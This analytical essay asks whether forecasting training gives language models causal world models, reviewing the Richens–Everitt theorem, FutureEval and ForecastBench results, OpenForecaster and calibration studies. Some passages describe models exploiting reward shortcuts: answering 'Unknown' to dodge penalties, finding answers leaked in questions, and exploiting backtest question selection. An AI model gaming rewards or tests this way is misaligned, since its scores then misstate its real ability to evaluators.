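The critique applies most strongly to a model trained on data from only one policy. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates it as a claim about world models. If a model represents people's preferences and the available technology separately from the policy rule, an economist can substitute a new rule and solve the model again. A model that has learned only the combined effect of all three will be wrong under the new rule, and more data from the old rule won't help.

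A forecaster that has seen many policies can better predict the effects of a new one. Suppose it has data from countries where people expect different rates of inflation. It will find that the constant in the regression is −1 where people expect 2%, −2 where they expect 4% and −5 where they expect 10%. It can then infer that the constant is −0.5 times expected inflation, and correctly predict no gain from an announced inflation rate of 6%. Lucas proposed estimating how the coefficients depend on policy. He thought this could work for changes in rules that the public discusses and understands, but not for arbitrary, unannounced decisions, because outsiders can't tell what people expect.

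*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general result about this kind of learning. It describes the environment as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. The agent's regret, *δ*, is the expected payoff of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy.

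The environment then changes through what Richens and Everitt call local interventions. A local intervention alters one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities. The theorem is:

If an agent's regret is at most *δ* under every mixture of local interventions, then in almost all environments its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. The error in each of the model's probabilities is at most *γ*(*δ*), which is zero when *δ* = 0 and grows in proportion to *δ* when *δ* is small.

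An agent with zero regret therefore reveals the whole causal network, both arrows and probabilities. If the agent has some regret, the weakest causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose policies with low regret.

The proof relies on two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, which is true of most forecasts but not of driving a car. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect their environment. The second is that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could succeed without learning anything about it. "Almost all" excludes environments where a variable's effects on the expected payoff cancel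 exactly. The agent may know which intervention has taken place, but it has to respond well without retraining.

The idea of the proof is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether output will rise and wins 1 if it is right. We want to know *p*, the probability that output rises if the government is made to adopt a 6% target. The agent bets against a rise, which shows only that *p* is below 0.5. Now suppose that with probability *q* the government adopts the target, and with probability 1 − *q* someone forces output up directly. Output then rises with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*). When *q* is small, the agent should bet on a rise. As *q* grows, it should switch to betting against one when this probability reaches one half:

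*qp* + (1 − *q*) = 1/2, so *p* = 1 − 1/(2*q*)

If the agent switches at *q* = 0.625, then *p* = 0.2. The same procedure with a 2% target gives the probability of a rise under that target. If the two probabilities differ, the target affects output. An observer can repeat this for the other variables and reconstruct the network from the agent's bets alone. Richens and Everitt tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments.

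Different causal networks can fit the same past data, so an agent needs causal knowledge to do well under so many changes. In the barometer example, a model in which the needle causes rain forecasts as well as the true one until someone pushes the needle. If an agent bets correctly after that and after every other possible intervention, its bets must match the true network's predictions.

The theorem's implications for the inside of the agent are less clear. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, but so would an immense table of correct decisions. A real system couldn't store such a table for a complicated environment, so it would need some compact way to produce the decisions. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a representation that a probe could find, or that the agent could use for a different kind of task.

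Rewarding an agent for success in many environments doesn't guarantee that it will learn a causal model. Richens and Everitt say that the reward gives the agent an incentive to learn one, but the agent will still fail if its data can't distinguish between the possible causes.

### Do news questions contain the right changes?

Event forecasting meets some of the theorem's conditions fairly well. A model's private forecast of an election doesn't affect the result, and the best probability clearly depends on how the world works. The question and any retrieved articles may also contain information about what has changed, such as a new tariff or a change of government. Supporters of the forecasting claim can point out that news from two hundred countries includes many such changes.

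The theorem requires low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable, including ones nobody has ever carried out. News questions cover only changes that occurred, and few of those resemble interventions. A central bank usually cuts interest rates because it sees the economy weakening, so unemployment often rises after a cut. A model can earn reward by treating the cut as a warning of higher unemployment. If a government then asked it whether to cut rates, the same association would wrongly suggest that a cut raises unemployment.

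Some events are closer to experiments because their causes have nothing to do with the economy, as when an earthquake closes a chip factory or a court strikes down a tariff on a technicality. A model could learn a good deal from such cases, much as Sims's economist could learn from past changes in a tax. But they are probably a small share of any set of questions written from the news, and the reward gives them no extra weight.

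Most training questions also have short horizons, because their outcomes must be known by the time training begins. If the model's knowledge cutoff was a year earlier, no question can require it to forecast more than a year ahead. Lee and colleagues' SpaceX question had a deadline about six months away. Lucas expected people to adapt slowly to most changes of policy, so a question may resolve while the old relation still holds. A model trained on such questions could learn to forecast the first months of an inflation but get no reward for forecasting what comes after, which is roughly where the Phillips curves went wrong.

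A good average score doesn't establish low regret under each change, either. Suppose 1% of the questions follow a real break in policy, and a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.50 on those and 0.15 on the rest. Its overall score is 0.1535, barely worse than the 0.15 it would get if it handled the breaks as well as the other questions. We also don't know the best achievable score on news questions, so 0.15 could be close to it or far from it.

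Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of changes will still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full network. This may be the most support the theorem can give the forecasting claim. A model could learn from news questions how markets respond to interest rate decisions, which happen often and in many countries, but learn very little about the first year of a new kind of tax.

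The theorem also doesn't show when a model acquires its causal knowledge. A pretrained language model was trained on many explanations of why the Phillips curve shifted, and it may already be able to solve the inflation example when prompted. Forecasting training could then improve its forecasts after a policy change just by making it use those explanations more often, as we would expect if the pretraining claim is true.

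## Language models that forecast without being trained to

If pretraining supplies the knowledge that forecasting needs, a general model should forecast well with no further training. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou et al., 2022) tested language models on Autocast, a dataset of thousands of questions from forecasting tournaments. The dataset came with a news archive sorted by date, so that a model could read the news up to the day of each forecast. The models did far worse than human forecasters, even after fine-tuning on older Autocast questions. But larger models did better, and so did models that received relevant articles.

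Today's general models have had far more pretraining than earlier ones, and their developers have also trained them to reason, write code and use search engines. They still count as off-the-shelf here if they have no known training specifically for forecasting.

### How old questions leak their answers

Backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened, can leak the answers through retrieved articles or pretraining data. Instructing a model to ignore this information doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models forecast as if the outcome were unknown.

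Even small leaks can change the result of a close comparison. The same review describes a backtest in which AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A system whose real score was 0.111 could reach 0.108 if leaks revealed the answers to 3% of the questions. AIA's developers found leaks in 1.65% of their search results, but a forecasting system may read many results for each question, so the share of questions affected could be higher.

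Another leak comes from the choice of questions, as Paleka and colleagues explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Suppose a researcher in January 2026 collects questions that resolved in 2025, including whether a prime minister will resign before 2030. That question could have resolved so early only if she resigned. A model that recognises that it is being backtested can therefore answer yes without knowing anything about her government, and a model that says yes too often will be rewarded for it.

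Live tournaments avoid these problems because nobody knows the answers yet.

### The live standings

Metaculus runs a regular tournament called FutureEval, in which bots answer questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) compares a team of ten bots with ten of the platform's best human forecasters, its "Pros", on 99 questions that both teams answered. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros didn't answer, then combined each team's forecasts. Each question was open to the bots for an hour and a half, while the Pros had three days and could discuss it with each other.

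For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it)

Zero is a tie. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 80%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 79.8%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average in each season:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
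|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to tell the teams apart (*p* = 0.935), but this does not prove a tie, since the 95% confidence interval in the spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Individual Pros still have an advantage, as four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

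People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the summer cup, with humans second and third, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI systems held the top two places when the cup ended in September, and AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won before. With so few questions, luck matters a lot. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the cup to an exhibition match.

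A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on hundreds of new questions at a time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported in July that the best system, from the company Cassi, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were all statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

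This comparison with superforecasters is weak, and Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected to it in *Not So Fast* (2026). The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and have not answered any of the questions given to the newer systems. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The Pros' results are better evidence because the Pros and the bots answered the same questions in the same week.

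### Which of the leaders had forecasting training?

The developers of some leading systems have described their models, and others have not:

| System | Result in 2026 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 | 1st of 173 bots in spring FutureEval | General models with several search tools; its maker mentions no fine-tuning |
| Preseen-Atlas | 2nd in spring FutureEval | Not public |
| Mantic | 4th in spring FutureEval | The company has fine-tuned a model, but it is unclear whether the tournament bot used it |
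| nostreambot | 11th in spring FutureEval | General models; the code is public |
| Metaculus's best in-house bot | 18th in spring FutureEval | GPT-5.1 with a standard prompt and a news search |
| Cassi | 1st on ForecastBench in July | Several models combined; the institute's description mentions no fine-tuning |
| xAI and Google DeepMind | Close to superforecasters on ForecastBench in July | Not public |
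| Torchcast | 1st on ForecastBench's preliminary board in July | Its own trained models and commercial ones |

GreeneiBot2 is the best evidence that off-the-shelf models can forecast well. On the questions that the Pros also answered, it scored slightly higher than one of them. Seven of the ten best bots in the spring came from students or hobbyists, who are unlikely to have trained a large model. The ten highest-placed makers who replied to a survey after the tournament all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts, though the survey doesn't rule out that some combined it with a model fine-tuned for forecasting.

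Forecasting performance also depends on the software around the model. Metaculus's in-house bots get a news summary and a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast each question five times and combine the answers. The best of them came first in early 2025, second in the next season, 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026, as other makers learned to search more widely and combine more forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

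These estimates suggest that much of a leading system's advantage can come from finding and combining evidence, without any change to the model's weights. Researchers should therefore compare a trained forecaster with a model that has the same search tools but wasn't trained to forecast. Otherwise, they could mistake better searching for a better world model.

### How much the market price contributes

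Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the market's price from ten days before the forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, calculates how much this helps. ForecastBench reports scores on an index:

Index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

On this scale, Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Dominus gives these scores for market questions in August 2026:

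| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models had no news articles, so the first row comes close to testing what they can predict from their weights alone. They did little better than forecasting 50% every time. They improved greatly when shown the market price, but copying it would have been more accurate. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price they were shown.

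This counts against the strongest version of the pretraining claim, but it doesn't show that the models lack a world model. An economist who hadn't read the news for a year would also struggle to predict whether a particular bill will pass next month. Half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, presumably often because recent news had nearly settled them. The baseline scores also pool 30 runs of a benchmark that began in 2024, so they probably include much weaker models than today's.

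The result shows that an overall forecasting score reveals little about where the information came from. Cassi's lead over the price is about 5.7 points, far less than the roughly 16 points by which having the price improved the baseline models' scores. Dominus tested every forecaster against the price and found that no lead was statistically significant after correction for 527 tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each lead would be significant if tested alone.

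### Forecasting and general capability

Models that are better at other things are broadly better at forecasting too, as we would expect if general training produces the knowledge behind good forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that the choice of model made the largest difference between bots in the first four FutureEval seasons, and that frontier models improved by about 0.9 points a month. Better prompts couldn't bring a weaker model up to the level of the best.

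In the spring survey of bot makers, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated with a bot's score at 0.42, the highest correlation among the 33 features surveyed. If the relation is real, it accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores (0.42² ≈ 0.18). Using at least one frontier model of any kind correlated at only 0.20, and using Claude Opus at about zero. None of these correlations was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

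The models' ranking also doesn't neatly follow a single scale of capability. Among Metaculus's in-house bots, GPT-5.1 beat the newer GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's o3, released the previous April, came fourth of 65. The differences between the top few were small enough to be luck.

In a more controlled comparison, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version scored higher every time. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, though the eight comparisons weren't fully independent because they used the same questions. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with high reasoning effort and 4.6 without it. Both versions had the same weights and the same kind of news summary, so the extra accuracy came from better use of what the model already knew and the news it was given.

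This fits the pretraining claim well. General training improved forecasting, and more reasoning improved it further without teaching the models anything new about the world. But newer general models also tend to have later knowledge cutoffs, so some of their lead may come from more recent information. Developers rarely publish full lists of their training data, and some could have included forecasting questions. People who build forecasting systems with the newest model may also take more care over the rest of the system.

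Even a perfect correlation would not show how much forecasting training could add. Well-read students usually do better in an economics exam, but they can still learn from an economics course.

Simple corrections to confidence can produce surprisingly large gains too. Many bot makers use Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability *p* with two constants fitted to old forecasts:

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

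When *b* is positive, this correction doesn't change how the questions rank. In Metaculus's tests it lowered the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. For comparison, GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 0.020 in October 2025, though the questions were different, so the correction might not have closed that gap. Still, a trained forecaster that improves by a similar amount may have learned little more than those two constants.

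### Forecasts from a frozen network

Tournament scores can't separate what is in a model's weights from what it reads. *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, looks for forecasting ability inside Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model from Alibaba, with its weights frozen. A single linear readout of the model's internal activity turns ordinary text sequences into series of numbers that resemble real ones. The readout can also be used to make simple forecasts.

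The model also gives consistent ranges. A forecast that gives a 90% chance of sales below 200, for example, shouldn't put the 50% point at 220. The model avoids such contradictions because every point comes from its probabilities over output tokens, which it computes in one pass.

A linear readout can sometimes forecast from a random network too, a method called reservoir computing, so the readout's success alone is modest evidence. Further training is more informative. During training on numerical series, pretrained models improved immediately, while models that started from random weights first went through a period in which the weight changes from different examples partly cancelled out. This suggests that pretraining had already organised the network in a way that helps it continue a series, and that fine-tuning adapted that organisation.

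But continuing a series is very different from forecasting an event. Text is full of tables, countdowns and repeated patterns, and a network can learn to continue these without learning what produces them. It might predict next summer's peak in air travel from previous summers without having learned that a pandemic would stop the flights. In the inflation example from Lucas's critique, a regression continued the pattern perfectly until the government announced a new target.

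Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, conclude that the evidence doesn't show language models extrapolating numerical series more accurately than specialised models. They cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy the same or improved it.

ForecastBench results show a similar difference between series and events. Half the questions are about series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, which uses only these questions. On market questions, which are more often about one-off events, Cassi was the only named system to rank above the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that language models have an advantage in looking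 up data and calculating how often something has happened before.

### How pretrained knowledge ages

Some of what a model learns in pretraining goes out of date. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai et al., 2024) tested this with Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates questions from each day's news. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions over four years. Retrieval reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

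Some of that fall is probably due to memory rather than forecasting skill, since a model may have read the answers to questions from before its cutoff but has to forecast later ones. The decline that continues after the cutoff is more interesting. A model may not know who the finance minister is, or that two parties have merged, and each missing fact makes later news harder to interpret.

Knowledge of mechanisms should last longer than knowledge of current facts, because the way governments react to a run on their currency changes more slowly than the names of their ministers. If a model understood mechanisms well, giving it the missing facts should restore most of its accuracy. Retrieval fell short of this in Daily Oracle. The model may have understood the mechanisms poorly, but it is also possible that the search missed important articles or that the model read them badly.

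More recent results are less discouraging. One of Metaculus's in-house bots used o3, which was about nine months old when the spring season began. With the help of a news search, it came fourth among the in-house bots and beat most newer models. Metaculus still advises bot makers to keep switching to recent models. ForecastBench leaves models out of its estimates of question difficulty once they are more than a year past their cutoff.

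### Questions about changes

Good scores on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025, and Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

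A correct conditional forecast can still give the wrong advice, as with interest rate cuts and unemployment. Voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already weak, so a causal forecast has to account for the state of the economy before the vote. Alexander proposes asking an AI for forecasts under many combinations of conditions, then comparing cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for a model. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works.

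Since nobody can rerun an election to check such forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see both what usually follows an event and what the event causes. If a general model predicted both correctly, that would be much stronger evidence that it had learned a causal model, at least of the game's world, than if it matched the Pros at forecasting the news.

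## OpenForecaster: what carries over from news questions to other tests

Off-the-shelf models already forecast well, so the case for fine-tuning them on forecasting depends on what it adds. OpenForecaster is a useful test case because Chandak and colleagues released it with its training data in December 2025 and tested it on trivia and science as well as news. It is a small language model, with eight billion parameters, built from Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason step by step.

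### Turning news into questions

Chandak and colleagues collected about 248,000 articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek's V3 model wrote up to three questions for each article, about 745,000 in total, with short answers taken word for word from the text. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick then rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and kept the best remaining question from each article. Further filtering left 52,183 questions. The dataset, called OpenForesight, cost about $2,200 to make.

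The questions are open-ended, such as "Who will become Ukraine's next prime minister?", so the model has to think of the possible answers itself. Chandak and colleagues prefer this format because lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a name than when it is yes or no.

About 45% of the answers are people's names and 20% are places. The questions include which country will host a climate summit and in which month Marvel will release a film. Many depend on knowing the people and plans involved, and few seem to need a long chain of cause and effect. A skewed dataset can still teach something general. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that networks trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with far too many dog breeds, learned visual features that were useful elsewhere. But it finds little evidence that current forecasting benchmarks have the same effect.

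More than 40% of the questions that Maverick selected contained their own answers, so it had to rewrite or reject them. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became a worse forecaster, probably because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. *Curating the Future*, the version of the paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives this problem more prominence. The shortcut worked on a large share of the questions, even though they ranged from tariffs to football. This is a warning for the forecasting claim, whose supporters expect shortcuts to fail across varied subjects.

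OpenForecaster also receives up to five short passages from a news archive before it answers. The search excludes anything from the last month before a question resolves, which reduces the risk that a passage reveals the answer. Retrieval improved accuracy by 9% to 18% across the models Chandak and colleagues tested, and using more than five passages helped little further.

### Why the model answered "Unknown"

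For each question, OpenForecaster gives one answer and the probability *q* that it is right. Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score to this format and reversed its sign, so that higher is better:

Score = 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right

Score = −*q*² if the answer is wrong

If an answer has a true probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected score is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

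But the expected score, *p*², is tiny when *p* is small. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.36, while one with a 5% chance has 0.0025. That is barely better than answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero, which always scores 0. When Chandak and colleagues trained the model on this score alone, about 40% of the time it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. Those answers gave it no feedback on which guesses would have been right.

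They fixed this by adding one point for every right answer. The expected reward for the 5% guess rises from 0.0025 to 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525, which is 21 times as much. Reporting *q* = *p* is still the best choice, because the extra point doesn't depend on *q*. With the new reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. It was also more accurate than the model trained on the Brier score alone, and its Brier score on the validation questions was just as good.

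Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that its average Brier score fell below zero, the score it would have received for assigning a probability of zero to every answer.

The final training run used the combined reward on all the open-ended questions, followed by the ordinary Brier score on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. It took about 1,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

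### Better answers or better confidence?

The main test had 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, after the release of Qwen3-8B. Chandak and colleagues took them from five outlets that were not in the training set, so that having learned one newspaper's habits would not help. OpenForecaster got 33% right. Its Brier score was better than that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. It was also more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but less accurate than several other large models. On 86 questions from an outside benchmark called FutureX, it was the most accurate model tested.

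Training improved both the model's answers and its confidence estimates. Accuracy rose from about 36% to 43% on a separate set of 207 questions from *The Guardian*, judging by the paper's breakdown by question type.

A version of the Murphy decomposition can separate the two. Averaged over many questions, Chandak and colleagues' version of the score equals:

Accuracy² + discrimination − calibration error

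Discrimination is now a measure of how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In one experiment, training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and the score from −0.009 to 0.086. The formula divides that gain as follows:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy² | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| Discrimination − calibration error | −0.046 | 0.036 | 0.082 |
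| Brier score | −0.009 | 0.086 | 0.095 |

About six-sevenths of the improvement came from the model stating more suitable levels of confidence. This fits the pretraining claim, but the rise in accuracy still needs an explanation, because a model cannot name the right prime minister just by changing how confident it is.

One of the paper's examples shows several things that training might change. The question asked who would give Harvard one week to hand over records about its exchange visitors. The retrieved articles described Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, giving the university 72 hours to answer a similar demand. Before training, the model named Noem with 95% probability, and after 400 training steps it still named her, but with 70% probability. After 800 steps, it took account of the question's background, which mentioned the Secretary of State, and correctly named Marco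 Rubio.

The drop from 95% to 70% is better calibration, and noticing the mention of the Secretary of State is better reading. The model may have got Rubio's name from training, because he took office in January 2025 and the training articles run until April. It also wrongly wrote that he had been Secretary of State in 2024. None of this requires a better understanding of how governments behave.

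In another example, the model recalled relevant information but did not use it. The question was when New York City would certify the results of its 24 June primary. The model put the usual time for certification at two to six weeks but answered 15 August, more than seven weeks after the primary. The correct answer, 15 July, was within that range.

Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model, gained much more from the same dataset. Its accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, enough to overtake Qwen3-235B. Unlike Qwen3-8B, it had no earlier reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may have come from learning to reason before answering. It may also have had more recent history to learn.

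Llama's results kept improving as Chandak and colleagues added training questions. This is some evidence for the forecasting claim, because learning to be less confident shouldn't take 50,000 questions. But a larger set of questions also contains more facts about recent events, which could explain the improvement. Researchers could test this by training one copy of Llama on the articles as ordinary text and another on the questions, then comparing their forecasts. If the copy trained on questions did much better, recent facts could not explain all of the gain.

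Another possibility is that the model has become better at reading. The AlphaBet paper examines this by retesting the method on an agent that does its own searching. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses OpenForesight to study what trained forecasters represent internally.

The gains also varied by subject. Accuracy on world news rose from 22% to 33%, but this was only about two more correct answers out of 20 questions. Accuracy did not improve on 67 questions about sport and football.

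### The same news in a different format

A model that understands politics better should do better on political questions in any format. Chandak and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on three sets of 20,000 questions, one all open-ended, one all yes-or-no, and one split evenly between the two.

Training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with open-ended ones, raising the score from −0.009 to 0.004. Training on a mix of the two improved forecasts on both types.

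Testing a model on a new question format is more demanding than testing it on a new source of questions in the same format. Turtel and colleagues found that a model trained on machine-written questions also improved on questions from Metaculus, where it beat a model about seven times its size that lacked this training. In both sets, the model had to give the probability of a stated outcome. The training therefore carried over to a new source, but OpenForecaster's results suggest that such training carries over much less easily to a new format.

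This counts against the forecasting claim, but open-ended training may have hidden an improvement in the model's knowledge. Such training rewards low probabilities, because even the most likely answer is usually wrong, so the model might give probabilities that are too low on yes-or-no questions. Scoring only how well it ranks the events by likelihood would reveal any such improvement.

### Confidence on trivia and science

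Chandak and colleagues then tested OpenForecaster on three general benchmarks, without retrieved articles. SimpleQA asks short questions about obscure facts, GPQA-Diamond asks difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. Calibration improved on all three, so some of what the model learned from the news carried over to subjects such as chemistry.

*Curating the Future* does not claim that the model's answers on these benchmarks became more accurate. Its main text reports the gain in calibration and leaves accuracy to a chart in the appendix. Its abstract also says that the calibration gains generalise, but mentions better accuracy only for predictions. A large gain in accuracy on science questions would have been striking, so the paper would probably have emphasised it.

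An earlier workshop version of the paper by Chandak and colleagues reports fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA, but a model can hallucinate less without gaining knowledge if it answers "I do not know" more often. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 right. If it gives 50 of its wrong answers a probability below 10%, a simple rule can replace those answers with "I do not know". The number of false answers falls from 80 to 30, while the number of correct answers stays at 20. That would make the model much more useful to a doctor or lawyer, but it would not give it a richer world model.

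These benchmarks are not a very fair test of whether forecasting builds general world models, either. Practice at forecasting elections is unlikely to teach a model who won an obscure prize in 1974. A fairer test would be to have the model work out the effects of an unfamiliar policy or find the flaw in a business plan. The lack of a reported accuracy gain on SimpleQA is therefore only weak evidence against the claim, and the better calibration gives it little support.

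### The same transfer without future events

If predicting the future caused the improvement in calibration, training on settled facts should not produce it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier Alibaba model, on factual questions in one experiment and mathematics problems in another. Neither set included future events.

The factual questions came from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine information from two paragraphs. Two-thirds of the 20,000 training examples had one or both of those paragraphs removed, so the model had to judge whether it had enough evidence, much as a forecaster does when the news articles don't settle a question.

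The reward was one point for a right answer minus the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result. This is mathematically the same as the score that led Chandak and colleagues' model to answer "Unknown", but it did not have that effect on HotpotQA, where accuracy reached 62%, almost the same as with a reward for correctness alone. The model probably kept answering because the answers were much easier to find, and an answer with a 62% chance of being right, given with 62% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.62² ≈ 0.38.

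Damani and colleagues then tested the model on six other sets of questions, including SimpleQA, GPQA and school mathematics. The table gives the averages. The third column shows how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The fourth shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | Right answers ranked above wrong ones | Calibration gap | Brier score (lower is better) |
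|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Reward for correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward halved the Brier score on unfamiliar tasks, while accuracy rose by only about three points, which Damani and colleagues describe as maintaining or slightly improving accuracy. Training the same starting model on the same questions with the correctness reward made calibration on the new tasks worse. The lower Brier score must therefore have come from rewarding honest confidence rather than from practising on those questions.

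A separate classifier could produce much of the same benefit. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to estimate whether each answer from the model trained for correctness was right. On the six new tasks, this reduced the Brier score from 0.46 to 0.27 without changing any answers.

The mathematics experiment showed even more clearly that a model's calibration can improve while its accuracy falls. In one version, the model trained first on 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty, then with the calibration reward. It had the best calibration of any method on unfamiliar tasks, but its accuracy on them fell significantly. Damani and colleagues suspect that training on the extra examples made it lose earlier knowledge.

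They suggest three possible reasons why calibration carries over to new tasks. Writing about its uncertainty may help the model notice weak points in an answer. Its confidence has to keep up with its changing ability during training, which may make the skill more robust. And since the same network produces both the answer and the confidence, it can use its internal representation of the problem to judge the answer's reliability. All three reasons would apply equally to history, mathematics or the news.

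The simplest explanation for OpenForecaster's results on science and trivia is that its reward included a calibration score. The comparison isn't exact, because the two projects started from different models and used different amounts of training. A direct test would be to train two copies of Qwen3-8B with the same reward, one on news questions and the other on older facts. If the copy trained on news became much better calibrated on science than the other, forecasting would be improving calibration beyond the effect of the reward.

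Forecasting might still be a practical way to teach calibration. Each day's news supplies new questions whose answers the model can't have memorised, whereas it may have seen the answers to trivia questions many times in pretraining. That would be a good reason to use forecasting data, but it has little to do with learning how the world works.

The model in Damani and colleagues' factual experiment became better at judging its own answers, not just less confident. Its score for ranking right answers above wrong ones rose from 0.54 to 0.68 on unfamiliar tasks, which a uniform reduction in confidence could not have caused. This skill is valuable, but it reflects knowledge about the model itself rather than about economics or politics.

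### Forecasts that contradict each other

A forecaster with a single, coherent picture of the world should give compatible answers to related questions. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a central bank cutting interest rates by June and, when asked separately, a 50% probability to the bank not doing so. These probabilities add up to 110%, when they should add up to 100%.

Anyone who bet on those beliefs would lose money. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bank cuts rates, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they would spend $1.10 to receive $1, and the trader who sold them the tickets would make 10 cents whatever the bank did. Economists call this guaranteed profit arbitrage, and researchers can use its size to measure how badly a set of forecasts contradicts itself.

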